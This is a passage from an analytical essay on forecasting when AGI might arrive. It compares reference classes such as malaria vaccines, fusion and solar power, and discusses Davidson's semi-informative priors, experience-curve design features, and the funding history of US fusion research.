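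In August 1984, less than four months after Heckler's announcement, US officials said that a malaria vaccine could be in use within about five years. Scientists had just found the gene for a protein on the parasite's surface. This work eventually led to the vaccine RTS,S, which dates from 1987, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend it for wide use until October 2021. In its main trial, four doses cut malaria cases among young children by about 36% over four years. The WHO recommended a second vaccine, R21, in 2023.

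Biology explains much of the delay. The malaria parasite has over 5,000 genes and changes form several times inside the body, while the Covid-19 virus makes only about 29 proteins. People who catch malaria repeatedly gain only partial protection. Money and caution mattered too. Malaria mostly kills children in poor countries, so companies had little prospect of profit. The disease was urgent throughout, but it never attracted spending close to that on Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Even after European regulators gave the RTS,S vaccine a favourable opinion in 2015, the World Health Organization waited six years for further evidence, including pilot programmes in Africa.

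### Known methods and unknown biology

Genome sequencing and vaccines each involve some problems that people knew how to solve and others that they didn't. Reading DNA, testing blood and manufacturing doses became fast once a method existed. Turning genes into cures, or producing immunity to HIV, depended on biology that nobody understood, and nobody could predict when someone would. The technologies cited for long timelines also involve both kinds of problem. IBM could deliver a bigger quantum chip on time because it already knew how to make qubits, but a useful quantum computer still needs far better ones.

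A known method doesn't guarantee speed. ITER's builders have had a detailed design for decades and are still far behind schedule. Cases are also easier to classify in hindsight. In early 2020, no mRNA vaccine had been approved for any disease, so a careful forecaster could have classed a Covid-19 vaccine as a problem that depended on unknown biology. Even Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, dropped both of its Covid-19 candidates in January 2021 because they produced weaker immune responses than natural infection.

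The disagreement about AGI is largely about which side of this split it is on. If larger versions of today's models are enough, AGI mostly requires producing more of something that already works, as sequencing most of the genome did after 1998. If Bouchard is right that continual learning and reliability are unsolved research problems, progress on existing benchmarks could be like sequencing the first 92% of the genome and give little idea of how long the rest will take.

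## Why can a list of examples not settle the matter?

Someone who accepted every fact about the late and early technologies would still not know which of them to compare AGI to. AGI would be both a software product and the most ambitious goal of a seventy-year-old research field, and each of those classes has its own base rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the reference class problem.

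Suppose a case belongs to two classes, B and C, and we want the chance of an outcome A. The two classes supply two numbers,

P(A given B) and P(A given C),

and these usually differ. The logician John Venn gave an example in 1876. John Smith is an Englishman aged fifty, and he has consumption (tuberculosis). What is the chance that he lives to sixty-one? With invented numbers, perhaps 70% of fifty-year-old Englishmen live that long but only 20% of people with consumption do. The obvious remedy is to look at fifty-year-old Englishmen with consumption. But the 70% and the 20% don't determine the rate in that smaller group, so someone has to collect new data. Smith also has a job, a diet and a family history, and each detail shrinks the class further, until it contains only Smith. With AGI this happens almost immediately.

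Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that frequentists and people who hold other theories of probability face versions of the same choice. Frequentists define a probability as how often something happens within a class, so they have to choose a class. People who count equally likely possibilities have to decide how to divide them up. People who think of probability as a physical tendency have to decide which features of the situation produce it. Even people who treat probability as a degree of belief have to decide which frequencies their beliefs should follow.

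Some versions of these theories escape the problem. One requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with each other, so one person could give AGI a 1% chance of arriving next year and another 99%, and neither would be mistaken. Hájek objects that such theories leave it unclear why anyone should use probabilities to make decisions.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as relative to a reference class. The chance given B and the chance given C are then both correct, and there is no third, "real" chance. This removes the philosophical puzzle, but Hájek concedes that people still need to know which number to act on.

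The practical problem is less severe for someone who makes many predictions. An insurer with a million customers can group them in different ways and see which grouping predicts deaths best. But AGI is an individual case, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem in this way but can't solve it for individual cases.

### Cases picked for their outcomes

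Both lists are also biased, because people chose the examples for how they turned out. A list of technologies chosen for being late will contain only late ones, however often technologies in general arrive on time.

People may do this without meaning to. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that most people look for analogies only until they find one that supports their forecast. One of their examples is an oil refinery that the US Environmental Protection Agency approved in Eastport, Maine. Officials decided the most comparable site was Milford Haven, an oil port in Wales, and considered no others. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

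A fairer sample would be a list that someone wrote before knowing the outcomes. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to score them from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant something that might still happen, and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

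About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite television broadcast directly to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, resolves the ambiguity using the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows odds of up to 5 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 83%. If those were the less likely ones, they must have given the first 100 more than 83% each, so they were very overconfident.

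A success rate of 45% is far from both the 0% and the 100% that the rival lists suggest. At that rate, three examples prove little. Three of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts drawn at random would all be failures about 16% of the time and all be successes about 9% of the time, while someone choosing the three could get either result every time.

The average hides a large difference between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright therefore suggests looking for technologies whose capabilities keep growing while their costs keep falling.

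Even if nobody picked the examples by their outcomes, we still have to choose which class AGI belongs to. It would certainly run on computers, which is a reason to give it the 80% figure for computing. But a sceptic could reply that AGI is more like human hibernation, because nobody in 1967 had hibernated, while many businesses already owned a computer.

Later research has the same limitation. Way and colleagues tested experience curves on 50 technologies, a much less selective sample than a list of three, but they forecast the costs of things people were already making. We can't use their results to predict when someone will first make something.

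### Two kinds of error

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, define technology forecasting to include predicting an invention, its timing, its performance and how fast it spreads. A forecaster can be good at one of these and bad at another.

Most of the fusion forecasts gave a year in which the first plant would work, while the solar projections concerned the growth of a product already on sale. Saying that fusion was late and solar was early therefore compares a mistake about invention with a mistake about growth. (The other cases are less tidy. Forecasts of the Covid-19 vaccines did date a first success, and the forecasts about self-driving cars included both the first service and the size of the fleet.)

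AI raises both kinds of question. The solar record is relevant to predicting how many people will pay for language models in 2030. But if today's methods can't produce an AI that keeps learning on the job as people do, predicting when someone will first build one is much more like predicting when a fusion plant will first work.

Both sides could be right. AI companies could sell far more than analysts project, and AGI could still arrive much later than those companies promise. Neither list rules out that combination.

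### What the weights do

People who are unsure which class AI belongs to can divide their confidence between the two. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose technologies in the late class have a 5% chance of arriving within ten years and those in the early class have a 60% chance. If w is the weight on the late class,

chance within ten years = w × 5% + (1 − w) × 60%.

With a weight of 20% on the late class, the forecast is 1% + 48% = 49%, and with a weight of 80%, it is 4% + 12% = 16%. Two people who agree on every base rate can therefore make forecasts that differ by a factor of about three.

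Changing the base rates matters less here. If new evidence doubled the late class's chance from 5% to 10%, the second forecast would rise only from 16% to 20%. Adding a fourth late technology to the list slightly improves the 5% estimate, but the disagreement is mostly about w.

Evidence about w has to come from features that are more common in one class than in the other. Suppose that 80% of early technologies have some feature, that 30% of late ones have it, and that AI has it too. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two figures:

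new odds = old odds × (80% ÷ 30%) ≈ old odds × 2.7.

Someone who began with even odds would now be about 73% confident that AI belongs with the early technologies, and their ten-year forecast would rise from 32.5% to 45%. If AI lacked the feature, their confidence would instead fall to 22% and their forecast to 17%. A second feature of the same strength would raise the 73% to 88%, but only if it were independent of the first, because two features that usually occur together are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

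The 80% and 30% figures are hard to establish from so few examples. With three technologies in each list, the only possible frequencies are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so one disputed case can change the answer substantially. Irrelevant features can also seem to distinguish the lists. If 100 irrelevant features are each as likely as not to be present in any given technology, about three will separate the six technologies perfectly by chance. A feature is much more convincing if someone proposed it for a reason and then tested it on technologies that weren't in either list.

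### Can people use analogies better?

In a 2004 draft of an article they published in 2007, Green and Armstrong tested whether a more careful procedure makes analogies more useful. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already happened and sent the descriptions to experts, with three to six possible outcomes for each conflict.

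Some of the experts simply predicted what would happen. Others had to follow these steps:

1. Describe as many similar conflicts as you can.
2. List how each one resembles the new conflict and how it differs.
3. Rate the similarity from 0 to 10.
4. Say which of the possible outcomes is closest to how that earlier conflict ended.

The researchers then made the forecast themselves, using the outcome of whichever analogy the expert had rated most similar.

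Experts who did not use structured analogies were right 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. This rose to 60% when the expert had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though that result comes from only 23 forecasts.

The procedure would also have been more accurate than experts' own judgement when the two conflicted. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies, the prediction was right 25% of the time, while following the analogies would have been right 45% of the time. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a related study by the same researchers, in which experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence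 ones 41%.

The evidence for the procedure is encouraging but limited. It did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from two of them, the dam and a sports pay dispute. Excluding those two, the averages are 36% with the procedure and 31% without it. Green and Armstrong didn't assign people to the methods at random, and they counted anyone who couldn't think of an analogy as an unaided expert. That could have left the better-informed people in the analogy group, although the experts who thought of none did about as well as the other unaided experts.

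This method is harder to apply to AGI than to a pay dispute, because many experts have lived through several pay disputes but nobody has seen several technologies like AGI arrive. The steps would still improve most arguments about timelines by making people list more than one case and write down the differences. It would also help to rate each case's similarity to AGI before looking up whether the technology was late.

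### Combining several models

The LessWrong post *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several reference classes and models together, then adjusting the result for what one knows about the case. It also recommends saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there is more than one.

The weighted average above is the simplest way to combine two classes, but it assumes that AI belongs entirely to one of them and that we don't know which. Statisticians have found that this assumption can make predictions worse. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the correct one, and as data accumulate, nearly all the weight can go to a single model. In 2011, Monteith and colleagues changed the method to weigh blends of models instead of individual models. The new version made better predictions in their tests, because a blend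 is often closer to the truth than any one model.

AGI could easily be a blend. Suppose it needs cheaper computing, which behaves like an early technology, and also a research breakthrough, which behaves like a late one. If the two are independent, the invented numbers from before give

60% × 5% = 3%.

If success requires two independent parts, with chances of 60% and 5%, the overall chance is 60% × 5% = 3%, which is lower than any weighted average of the two. If either part is enough, the chance is 1 − (40% × 95%) = 62%, which is higher than any weighted average. How the parts combine matters as much as their weights, and a list of past technologies contains no information about how they combine.

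Combining more cases doesn't always improve forecasts. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of using all of their experts' analogies, and each was right 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for using only the most similar analogy.

Adjusting for the details is hard too. The clock speed of computer chips rose for decades and then stalled around 2004, partly because smaller transistors leaked too much current. Engineers had warned in a 2001 industry roadmap that progress might stall as early as 2003, but the roadmaps continued to include very optimistic targets for chip speeds until 2007. People in the industry knew what could end the trend, but not whether someone would find a way around it.

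### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to rely less on any single reference class. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI hasn't arrived. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

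One simple way to estimate the chance of AGI is to treat each year as a trial that could have produced it and apply a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. There were 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, and the chance by 2036 was about 20%. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is too optimistic for a hard research project.

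Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a smaller first-trial probability, 1/N. After n failures the estimated chance for the next trial is

E(p) = 1 ÷ (N + n/v).

The number v, which Davidson calls "virtual successes" and mostly sets to 1, controls how quickly failures lower the person's estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then 100 failures reduce the estimate to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10.

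The choice of N matters far more, and this is where reference classes come back in:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
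| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The first class is based on 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. Davidson lowered the cautious estimate because a list of successes leaves out the failures. The third class is a check on the method, since giving every ambitious technology a high first-trial probability would imply an implausible number of world-changing inventions every decade.

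Davidson settles on 1/300. When v is 1, the yearly chances combine into a short formula for the next m years:

chance = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1).

For the 16 years to the end of 2036, that gives 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%.

A trial doesn't have to be a year, though. It could be a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done, or a 1% increase in the most computing power (compute) anyone has used to develop one AI system. These are the resulting chances of AGI by 2036:

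| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central estimate almost quadruples between the first row and the last. The reason is that research and compute were growing unusually fast, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036. Davidson took the growth of AI research to be 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research in general. (About half the weight in the central compute estimate is also on a late starting date, which leaves fewer past failures to count.)

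Davidson's overall estimate gives each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. The resulting probability of AGI is about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With other inputs that Davidson finds plausible, the 2036 figure ranges from 1% to 18%.

So the method doesn't escape the reference class problem. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that the result depends very heavily on the choice of classes, and the choice of trial adds another judgement of the same kind. The method is good for showing what a forecaster has to believe. In this framework, the decades of failure alone can't justify giving AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036. A forecaster who goes that low must also think that the sensible expectation in 1956 was that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

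A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of that article, called the approach useless, saying that AGI has no clear "first trial" and that no sensible probability can be attached to one. Davidson argues that the trials needn't be real, since they are only a way to produce a reasonable spread of dates. Davidson also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances in the early years, but after about 50 years the two models' yearly estimates were within a factor of two. This answers part of the objection, but the first-trial probability is still a matter of judgement.

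Some of the inputs are also out of date. For compute, Davidson averaged two scenarios for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2036. A cost of $100 million gives an 11% chance of AGI by that year, and $100 billion gives 20%. Companies passed $100 million years ago, which favours the higher figure, but none of the extra trials they have paid for since 2020 has produced AGI, which counts against it.

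With calendar years as trials, the estimate falls every year that AGI doesn't arrive. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failures, and the chance for the following ten years will be 10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6%. That figure would be the same if AI hadn't improved since 1956, because the person in isolation never hears about progress. Davidson listed this as a weakness in 2021 and thought it made the near-term estimates too high, since AI was then far from AGI. The closer AI gets to AGI, the more likely this omission is to make them too low.

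## Do design features predict how fast a technology improves?

Solar panels get much cheaper as more are built, but nuclear power plants don't. If design explains the difference, forecasters could look for the same design features in a new technology before it has a track record. They could then choose comparison cases by those features instead of by how the cases turned out.

The most developed proposal of this kind comes from research on clean energy. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) reviewed published experience rates (the fall in cost with each doubling of production) and attributed the large differences between them to two features, design complexity and the need for customisation. They compared 12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020).

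### Complexity and customisation

Design complexity depends on how many parts a technology has and how tightly they are connected. In Roberts's interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggests testing for it by asking whether replacing one part with a better one would require changing many other parts, and whether engineers know how to change them. A phone has many parts, but it will run on a bigger battery of the same voltage without other changes. A wind turbine with longer blades will eventually fall apart unless engineers redesign the rest of it.

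The need for customisation is how much the design has to change from one site or customer to the next. A solar panel in India looks much like one in Switzerland, while a biomass power plant has to suit the fuel it will burn. "Mass-customised" products fall between these extremes, with a common core and some local adjustments.

Each feature has three levels, which gives a grid of nine boxes. Malhotra and Schmidt group the boxes into three types:

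| Type | Design | Examples | One measured experience rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple and standardised | Solar modules, LED lamps | Solar modules, 23% |
| 2 | Design-intensive, mass-customised or both | Wind turbines, cars, rooftop solar systems | Onshore wind, 12% |
| 3 | Complex, customised or both | Nuclear plants, gas plants, building retrofits | Nuclear fission, 2% |

Lithium-ion batteries, which are fairly standardised within each chemistry, have a rate of about 20%.

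Complex technologies improve slowly partly because engineers can't easily simulate them or test them in a laboratory, so they have to learn from full-size plants. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* points out that a nuclear plant can take ten years from the first feasibility study to operation, so engineers can wait ten years to find out whether a new idea works. With customised technologies, much of what engineers learn at one site may be useless at the next.

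Schmidt has since added a third feature, the number of steps in the manufacturing process. The technologies that improve fastest seem to be simple products that take many steps to make. A stone axe is simple and standardised, but nobody expects stone axes to become dramatically cheaper, because making one takes only a few steps. A solar module takes hundreds, and most of the savings came from improving those steps, for instance by slicing the silicon more thinly.

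Technologies can also move from one type to another. Early wind turbines came in many designs for local conditions, and manufacturers later converged on common platforms. France and South Korea reduced the cost of nuclear power somewhat through centralised national programmes, though by much less than solar's costs fell. Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues sorted technologies by the same types in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature* and compared stages of growth. In 35 of 49 cases, the experience rate was higher once growth accelerated than in the early years. A technology's design therefore does not permanently determine its experience rate.

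Schmidt thinks the grid can distinguish a technology with a rate of 10–12% from one with a rate of 20–25%, but probably not 12% from 15%. Even that would improve on current practice. He complains that most studies of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air borrow solar's rate, although no such machine will ever be as small and mass-produced as a solar panel.

### Why connected parts slow improvement

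A mathematical model offers a reason why complexity should matter. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, treat a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. A change to any part affects d parts, meaning itself and d − 1 others. Innovation then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the d parts that a change to it would affect.
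3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the change if their total cost has fallen, and otherwise discard it.

Suppose each new idea for a part gives it a cost between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each part currently costs 0.1. If the parts are independent, one new idea in ten is an improvement. If each change affects two parts, their new costs must total less than 0.2, which happens one time in 50. With three parts, the new costs must total less than 0.3, which happens about one time in 220.

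Over a long period, the model gives

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. This has the same form as Wright's law, if cumulative production is a good stand-in for the number of attempts. It also follows that halving the cost takes γ × d doublings. With γ = 1, the experience rate is 50% for independent parts, 21% when each change affects three parts and 8% when it affects eight.

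The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement, which fits Schmidt's example of the phone. When some parts have more connections than others, the parts that are hardest to improve eventually make up most of the cost. Costs may then barely change for a long time and fall suddenly when someone improves one of those parts.

The model greatly simplifies invention by assuming that inventors try ideas at random, that they never learn from earlier attempts, and that the connections between parts never change. The value of d also depends on how finely someone divides up the design. An engineer who treats a car's fuel system as one part will get a different value from one who counts every pipe and valve.

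### Testing the features on other technologies

Malhotra and Schmidt already knew the experience rates when they chose their two design features, so the fit between the features and the rates is weak evidence that such features predict how fast a technology improves. Larger samples give a better test.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, studied 27 technologies whose performance improved by 3% to 65% a year. To estimate how much the parts of each technology interfere with each other, they took its 100 most-cited patents and counted six words that inventors use when describing such problems, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome". Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so this measure accounts for about 31% of the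 variation in improvement rates.

The word count is a crude measure, however. It ranks MRI scanners third from the bottom for interactions, although Basnet and Magee elsewhere give an MRI machine as an example of a complex product. They also had to exclude genome sequencing, one of the technologies people cite to argue for short AI timelines, because its patents contain so many chemical formulas that the count meant little.

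*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared "granular" energy technologies, which come in many small, cheap units, with "lumpy" ones, which come in a few large, expensive units. Granular technologies generally had higher experience rates, and unit size accounted for 33% of the variation in those rates.

That result could have been an artefact of the usual way of calculating the rates, which counts doublings of total capacity and so mixes savings from making more units with savings from making each unit bigger. Wilson and colleagues therefore also counted doublings in the number of units and removed the savings from size. Unit size again accounted for 33% of the variation.

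Both studies leave about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. We also can't add the two results together, because small things tend to have fewer parts, so small size and simple design are not independent evidence. In Wilson and colleagues' data on products that consume energy, the cost of a unit accounts for 77% of the variation in its number of parts.

Large units can also get cheaper by becoming larger. Bigger plants explain almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. And small units don't always spread quickly. Cars took unusually long to go from 1% to 50% of their market because they needed roads and changes in how people lived.

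### What the features imply for fusion

Fusion has no experience rate, because nobody has built a commercial plant. Tang, Noll and colleagues (2026), in *Nature Energy*, used design features to estimate one in advance. Schmidt, who developed the typology with Malhotra, co-wrote the paper. Earlier cost projections assumed rates of 8–20%, a range that Tang and colleagues call "highly arbitrary".

They began with three features that earlier research had linked to experience rates: unit size, design complexity and the need for customisation. After interviewing fusion experts, they scored the two dominant designs, magnetic reactors such as tokamaks and reactors that use lasers, on these features. They rated fusion plants as large and extraordinarily complex, with an intermediate need for customisation. They then inferred an experience rate of 2–8% for fusion from the rates of existing technologies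 with similar scores.

That would make a large difference to the cost of fusion power. The calculation used earlier for solar panels gives the number of doublings needed to halve the cost at each rate:

| Experience rate | Technology | Doublings to halve the cost | Growth in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Fission, and the low estimate for fusion | 34.3 | 21 billion times |
| 8% | The high estimate for fusion | 8.3 | 318 times |
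| 12% | Onshore wind | 5.4 | 43 times |
| 20% | Lithium-ion batteries | 3.1 | 9 times |
| 23% | Solar modules | 2.7 | 6 times |

If the cost of a fusion plant fell by 20% with each doubling of the number built, it would halve by the ninth plant. At 8%, it would halve by the 318th. At 2%, it would never halve in practice, and the hundredth plant would cost 87% as much as the first. If the first plants are expensive, as Tang and colleagues expect, fusion may never compete with cheaper sources of clean power.

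The lead author, Lingxi Tang, told the IET, a British engineering institution, that the study was the first to give an evidence-backed range for fusion. That range is better grounded than a rate borrowed from solar power, but the evidence is indirect. The experts scored machines that don't exist yet, and the features predict rates only loosely even for existing machines. The range is also wide, with the number of doublings needed differing by a factor of about four between its two ends.

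The estimate also doesn't cover every kind of reactor. Helion's machine, for example, squeezes the fuel with magnetic pulses and belongs to neither of the two dominant groups. Its first plant is meant to produce 50 megawatts, an eighth of the output planned for Commonwealth's ARC, so it would probably score better on size. Tang and colleagues encourage researchers to look for alternative designs whose costs could fall faster.

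In *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects*, Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025) find that power plant costs are better explained by treating savings from scale and savings from learning separately. They also find that using learning alone may underestimate cost declines for new technologies.

*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes a method that applies experience curves to a plant's repeated parts, such as magnets and lasers, rather than to the whole plant. Counting magnets instead of plants doesn't add doublings after the first plant, since a hundred identical plants contain a hundred times as many magnets as one. But a magnet is smaller and more standardised than a power plant, so it may have a higher experience rate. Magnet makers can also gain experience by selling to other customers, and the first plant may already need enough magnets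 for several doublings.

### Scoring AI on the same features

These studies are about energy and other hardware. The scores below apply the studies' design features to AI. They aren't a published result, and others could reasonably score some rows differently.

| Unit | Size | Design complexity | Need for customisation | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of a trained model | Tiny | Simple to copy | None | 1 |
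| An answer from a model | Tiny | Simple for the user, with many steps behind it | Low | 1 |
| A data centre | Very large | Design-intensive | Some, for site and power supply | 2 |
| A frontier training run | Very large | Complex | Low | 3 |
| AI fitted to a workplace | Small to medium | Varies | Medium to high | 2 or 3 |

(A frontier training run is the process of creating one of the most capable models.)

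A finished AI model can spread easily because it is easy to copy, but that is different from improving quickly. People who expect fast progress can point to the first row. Copies of a model are identical and cost almost nothing to make, so AI beats even solar panels on size and standardisation. But copying a file, like making Schmidt's stone axe, takes so few steps that there is hardly anything to improve, and the millionth copy isn't usefully cheaper than the tenth.

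An answer is a better unit for studying cost. Companies produce enormous numbers of answers and can save money at many stages, from making the chips to running the software. Schmidt thinks this combination of a standard product and a complicated production process leads to high experience rates.

A data centre can cost billions of dollars and draw hundreds of megawatts, as a nuclear plant can, but it is built more like a solar farm because most of it consists of identical chips in identical racks. Wilson and colleagues looked at cost overruns in 350 electricity projects. Overruns tended to get worse with project size for nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants, but better for solar and wind farms, which builders put together from standard units.

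Chips are also easier to design than machines such as engines, and Basnet and Magee describe research by the engineer Daniel Whitney on why. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can keep their components from disturbing each other. Machines that process a lot of power produce strong side effects, such as heat and vibration, and designers spend much of their time controlling these effects. A large data centre presents both kinds of design problem, because its chips process information but together need cooling and electricity on the scale of heavy industry.

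Frontier training runs are the best case for a sceptic, because they are expensive and companies do few of them. They also do badly on Schmidt's test, because a change to the training data or the model's structure can affect many abilities at once, often in ways developers can't predict. But AI researchers can try an idea on a small, cheap model first, an option nuclear engineers mostly lack. Results don't always carry over to the large model, but a failed idea takes up days or weeks instead of a decade. The size of a run also isn't in itself evidence of slow improvement, since developers have made models better partly by making the runs larger, much as coal power got cheaper through bigger plants.

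The last row is the hardest to score. An AI system that does a company's accounts has to work with that company's records, software and rules, just as a retrofit has to suit an existing building. If every employer needs its own engineering project, workplace AI is a Type 3 technology. If one general model can do the job when given instructions in plain language, workplace AI is closer to the common platforms that wind turbine makers adopted, and belongs in Type 2.

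The choice between these units greatly changes the forecast. If cumulative production doubles ten times, or grows about a thousandfold, the cost falls by 93% at solar's experience rate of 23%, by 72% at onshore wind's 12%, and by only 18% at fission's 2%. These rates, one from each type, aren't estimates for AI, but they show how two people could use the same grid and reach opposite conclusions, one by counting answers and the other by counting training runs. The number of doublings also depends on the unit, since answers accumulate much faster than training runs.

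So the grid makes the disagreement easier to resolve, but it doesn't end reference class tennis. The natural unit is the answer when estimating what it will cost to use AI in 2030, the workplace when estimating how soon AI will change accountancy, and the training run when estimating the cost of developing the next frontier model. People asking about AGI usually have a different question, which is when someone will first build it.

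### The date of a first success

The main objection to using these features in the AI debate is that they predict how quickly a working product gets cheaper, not when it will first exist. Tang and colleagues' estimate for fusion would be the same whether the first commercial plant opened in 2033 or in 2060. The same objection applies to Wright's law.

All the evidence that these features matter comes from technologies that already worked, but they plausibly matter before the first success too. Inventors work by trial and error, and they will probably need longer to get anything working if every change upsets ten other parts or every test takes ten years. This would favour AI, where tests are quick, but a forecaster would also need to know how many attempts AGI will take.

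Standardisation, one of these features, might even slow a technology's improvement. Malhotra warns that standardising too early can shut out better designs. The transformer has become the standard design for language models, which helps engineers make those models cheaper. If Sutskever is right that today's methods lack something important, this standardisation could delay AGI by drawing money and people away from the alternatives.

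A technology can be invented quickly even if it is hard to produce or make cheaper, and ease of production doesn't guarantee quick invention. Nuclear fission scores badly on size and complexity, and its costs have hardly fallen with experience. Yet scientists discovered fission in December 1938 and had a reactor running in Chicago four years later, and by 1954 a reactor was supplying power to a Soviet grid. Vaccine doses, by contrast, are small and standardised, and factories can make billions of them. A Covid-19 vaccine and an HIV vaccine would score nearly the same on these features, but the first took 326 days and the second still doesn't exist. An HIV vaccine would probably be easy to manufacture if anyone knew how to design one. Similarly, an AGI would probably be as easy to copy as today's models, but that doesn't mean it will be quick to invent.

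## Do money and feedback loops put AI among the fast technologies?

People who expect AGI soon often argue that AI has two advantages fusion never had: enormous sums of money, and products that help pay for or even design their successors. Either could bring forward the date of a first success, which can't be predicted from a technology's design features. Fusion is the best test of the effect of money, because the US government once published projected dates for achieving it under different budgets.

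### What the 1976 fusion plan promised

*Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), published by the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), described five versions of the American fusion programme, called Logics. The goal was a demonstration reactor, a working power plant from which companies could develop commercial ones.

| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor running | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
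|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | None given |
| II | Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The slower plan, Logic II, would have cost $1.5 billion more than Logic IV, mainly because the laboratories would have had to run for another twelve years.

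Congress never fully funded any of the versions that had a date. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists the funding for each year. In 1978 dollars, the total from 1978 to 1998 was about $4.5 billion, or 29% of the cost of Logic III. In 1978, Congress provided slightly more than Logic II required, but it provided less than Logic II required in every year from 1980 onwards. In 1995, when Logic III called for $1.04 billion, the programme got the equivalent of about $170 million.

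In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee that wrote the plan, writes that Congress made it law in 1980, with a target of $20 billion over 20 years. But the energy crisis was ending, and he says the government never carried out the law's provisions. In the 1990s Congress cut the fusion budget by a third in one year and ordered the largest American tokamak to close.

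This history weakens the use of fusion as an example of a failed forecast, because fusion never received the funding that planners said it would need. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) blames fusion's failure mainly on a lack of funding, and estimates that $30 billion a year from 1980 would probably have started a fusion revolution by about 2000.

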